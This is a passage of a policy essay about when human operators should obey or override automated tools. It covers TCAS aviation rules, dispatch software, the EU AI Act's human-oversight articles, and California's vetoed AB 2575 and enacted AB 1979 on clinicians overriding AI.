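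German investigators found that the crews had incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Russian aircraft's manual described obeying the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were hurt.

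In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, clarified that pilots must follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, even if the controller tells them something else, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over. American flight rules also allow pilots to depart from a controller's clearance in response to TCAS. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one crew does not follow them.

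### When a duty to obey is sound

The main argument for obeying TCAS is that each crew's action has to fit the other's. Suppose each crew manoeuvres against its TCAS instruction in 10% of encounters, independently of the other crew. The chance that exactly one of them does so is

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

So in 18% of encounters, both aircraft would climb or both would descend. A crew with a sensible reason for its choice could still cause a collision, because it cannot know what the other crew has decided.

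TCAS also has better information than the pilots it instructs. It usually gives its instruction between 15 and 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and pilots can seldom judge another aircraft's path by eye in that time, especially at night. Obeying a false instruction usually does little harm, since the aircraft only climbs or descends briefly. Pilots also know the main exceptions in advance. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority.

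Cardiac arrest warnings meet few of these conditions. No second dispatcher is making a matching move, the dispatcher can learn more by questioning the caller, and an unnecessary response may delay help to someone else. Still, on the Copenhagen figures, a service that considers a missed arrest worse than 28 false responses would have good reason to require dispatchers to follow every warning, except in listed cases such as when the patient is talking. The service would then have to accept responsibility for the false responses, because the dispatcher would have had no choice.

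The coordination argument applies better to assigning ambulances in a major incident. If several dispatchers share the same ambulances, one who overrides the software may take the ambulance it had assigned to a colleague's patient. A duty to follow the software could prevent this if the software has accurate ambulance locations, which London's often lacked in 1992.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is one of the few laws that deal directly with overriding AI in emergency work. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes police, fire or ambulance crews, or triages emergency patients. The list also includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén, the Spanish system for protecting women from violent partners, would probably count as one if it meets the Act's definition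 of AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret their output correctly. That person must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a system would not comply if a dispatcher could not dismiss its cardiac arrest warnings.

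Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. An ambulance service must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it finds that the system may endanger people, it must stop using it and inform the company and the authorities. It must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

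The reference to authority and support comes close to requiring organisational backing, but the Act does not define either word, and neither article forbids an employer from punishing an operator for an override. A service could train its dispatchers, give them a button for dismissing warnings and state in its policy that they have the final decision, yet still reprimand every dispatcher who dismissed a correct warning. A reprimanded dispatcher would have to argue that this was a failure of support. EU whistleblower law might protect dispatchers who reported that they lacked this authority in practice, but it would not clearly protect them for overriding a warning.

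These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. They will now apply to the listed emergency-call and triage systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which may include some sepsis tools, from 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the revised timetable. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use, so some ambulance services may have until then to comply.

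### What AB 2575 would have protected

In February 2026, California Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575, which aimed to protect health workers from employers who might punish them for overriding an algorithm. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she describes a "double bind" in which health workers take the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it.

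The bill began with three protections, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes in its analysis of the 9 April version. First, employers would have had to notify staff of their right to override a tool if, in their judgment, this was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. New staff would have received this notice when they were hired, and all staff at least 90 days before a new tool came into use. Second, the bill would have banned retaliation against workers for overriding or complying with a tool. Third, it would have barred developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden the tool.

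Legislators weakened the notice and then removed it. Under the committee's amendments, the notice would have stated that workers could override a tool when necessary to meet the standard of care, a stricter test than when appropriate for the patient. The California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026), as amended on 18 June, replaces the notice with a right for staff to request information about the tools they use. The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, drops that right too. It contains only the retaliation and liability provisions and a declaration that workers should be free to use their professional judgment.

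The bill's retaliation provision would have barred employers from punishing workers who provide direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," a clinical decision support system. Covering both choices mattered because, if the bill had protected only overrides, a nurse who was unsure about an alert would have been safer ignoring it, whatever the patient needed.

Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies. But they would not have had to follow a policy that required them to accept a tool's output or barred them from overriding it. Otherwise, a hospital could have removed the protection by writing a policy that nurses must obey the sepsis alert.

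Suppose a triage tool wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the tool was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's mistake and the death. The bill's liability provision would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool. California law already prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the two rules together would have stopped a company from shifting all the responsibility to either the machine or the nurse.

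Defendants could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault, or shown that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly disclosing the tool's limits. The provision also did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

The bill would clearly have covered a triage nurse but not a police officer. It is less clear whether a dispatcher who coaches a caller through chest compressions provides direct patient care.

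### The nurses' case and the hospitals' objection

Nurses argued that they catch errors that would otherwise reach patients and need to be able to speak up when a tool is wrong. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union leader Sandy Reding claims that health care corporations want machines to overrule nurses and nurses to stay quiet about it. Carmen Comsti, who handles government relations for the California Nurses Association, told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a professional duty to warn doctors and hospitals about anything that may harm a patient. An employer who punishes a nurse for an override may therefore be punishing her for doing her job. Comsti also said that nurses often cannot double-check a tool because they do not know what information it has used.

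These are mostly arguments from interested parties, and they do not show how often employers punish overrides. The small commercial poll of American nurses suggests that some have this fear. The juror studies suggest that overriding a tool brings more blame when a patient is harmed.

Hospitals objected that the bill would stop them from correcting bad overrides. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to the state Senate from a coalition representing hospitals, doctors and health insurers, argues that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review or supervision. It says hospitals could be held liable for using peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's work, or for disciplining someone whose override had harmed a patient. The coalition thought some hospitals might stop using helpful tools as a result.

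The objection has merit because clinicians who override a formula often do worse than the formula. A hospital that could not review overrides would therefore leave some patients less safe. It would also lose the chance to learn when the tool, rather than the nurse, was wrong.

But the objection doesn't fit the enrolled text well. The coalition wrote on 18 August, and legislators amended the bill three more times that month. The final version expressly preserved workers' duties under hospital medical staff bylaws, which usually govern peer review of doctors. An employer could also have disciplined a nurse who missed obvious signs of illness, because the reason would have been her poor assessment and not solely the override. The hospital association's later summary, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, still describes the bill as banning adverse action against a worker even when a patient is harmed,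 which is true only if the employer acted solely because of the override.

A narrower version of the objection still holds, because almost any discipline after a bad override could lead to a dispute about the employer's real reason. A hospital might also avoid reviewing a nurse's decision if it expected the nurse to file a complaint. Investigating complaints would also have cost money. Before the last amendments, the Labor Commissioner's office estimated that the bill would cost it $3–7 million a year, according to Capitol Weekly.

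### The veto and AB 1979

The Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 51 votes to 16, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he did so because the Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability provision in his veto message, so it is unknown whether he objected to that too. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

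The bill's drafters had tried to avoid this problem. Under the enrolled text, the Commissioner could consider evidence that an employer had acted for another reason, such as poor care, but did not have to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care. In practice, these questions would be hard to separate. If a hospital claims that it suspended a nurse for a dangerous assessment, and she replies that this is an excuse, the Commissioner has to judge whether the claim is believable, which is difficult for someone who cannot tell a dangerous assessment from a reasonable one.

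An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *AB 858* (2022), went further to avoid the problem. It would have protected hospital workers who asked to override a tool or discussed doing so, but an override would have needed a physician's approval, and the Commissioner could not have heard complaints about retaliation for carrying one out. Newsom vetoed that bill as well. Its protection would have been of little use in an emergency, when a nurse may not have time to get a physician's approval before acting.

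On the day he vetoed AB 2575, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed clinicians' ability to use independent professional judgment when AI informs patient care. They may not let AI perform by itself tasks that require a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff to perform them. The state's medical boards can take action against doctors who break the law.

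World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the *Mercury News*, describes the hospital association and the state's main doctors' association as neutral on this law. A spokesman for the hospital association said that clinicians should have the final decision about patient care. Hospitals and nurses therefore agreed, at least in public, that clinicians should have authority to override, but they disagreed about what an employer may do to someone who uses it.

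AB 1979 leaves that dispute unresolved. A hospital that punished every override would do little to preserve independent judgment, and someone might persuade a court or regulator that it had broken the law. But a nurse who lost her job would have to argue this without the specific ban on retaliation that AB 2575 contained. Newsom also signed limits on how employers use AI to fire people (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). These might help if software singled out nurses who override often, but they do not address a manager who singles them out herself.

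### Protecting overrides and still reviewing them

The table compares the rules by what they give or require. General laws on whistleblowing and employment may add further protection.

| Rule | Authority to depart | Protection afterwards | Duty to report | Duty to obey the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pilots | Yes, in an emergency | From the regulator, if the emergency required it | Tell the controller, and report to the FAA if asked | No |
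| US nuclear plants | Yes, with a senior operator's approval | From the regulator, if the conditions are met | Within an hour | No |
| UK fire services | Yes, in exceptional circumstances | Depends on the service | Record the reasons | No |
| Collision avoidance | Yes, from the controller's instruction | From the regulator | Tell the controller | Yes, unless unsafe |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Unspecified "support" | Mostly on the service and the company | No |
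| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Yes, within professional duties | From the employer | No | No |
| AB 1979 | Yes, for licensed clinicians | None specific to overrides | No | No |

AB 2575 is the only rule in the table that would have specifically protected an operator from her own employer. Whether a better version could do this without preventing clinical review depends largely on how it treats good faith. A triage nurse might honestly believe an alert is wrong, but only because she keeps mistaking gasping for normal breathing. Her honesty is a good reason not to punish her, but her next patient would still be at risk, so her hospital has to be able to examine her decisions, retrain her and, if that fails, move her to other work.

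A rule could protect good-faith overrides from punishment while still allowing correction, such as retraining. A hospital would have to treat a nurse who wrongly followed an alert the same way as one who wrongly overrode it, since otherwise retraining could become a penalty for overriding. The rule would not protect reckless decisions, and neither does a just culture.

The word "solely" in AB 2575 was too weak to protect workers who override alerts. If a nurse overrode an alert and also forgot to record a patient's temperature, a hospital could suspend her and cite the missing temperature as a second reason, even if it had never suspended anyone else for that omission. But a rule that banned discipline whenever an override played any part would be too strong, because a hospital can hardly correct a bad override without taking it into account.

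It would be better to ask whether the employer treats equally good decisions equally. Suppose patients at a large hospital group were harmed after 100 decisions to override the tool and 100 decisions to follow it. Clinicians review all 200 decisions without knowing what the tool recommended, and find that 20 in each group fell below the standard of care. The hospitals disciplined 15 of the 20 workers who had overridden the tool, but only 3 of the 20 who had followed it. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the Labor Commissioner would need no medical knowledge to see it, because the clinicians would already have judged the quality of care.

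This would answer much of Newsom's objection, but a small hospital might have only two or three such cases a year, too few for a comparison. The Commissioner would then have to look for other evidence, such as a manager's email telling staff to stop ignoring alerts. The reviewing clinicians would also need some independence from the managers who bought the tool. If both worked for the same hospital, a nurse might reasonably doubt that the clinicians would find in her favour.

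Another useful idea from the older emergency rules is to require a report in return for protection. A nurse could qualify by recording, before she knows the outcome, a brief reason for overriding or following an alert. The nuclear rule's requirement for prior approval would be harder to copy, because a reactor control room normally has a second qualified person on duty, while a dispatch supervisor may be busy with another call.
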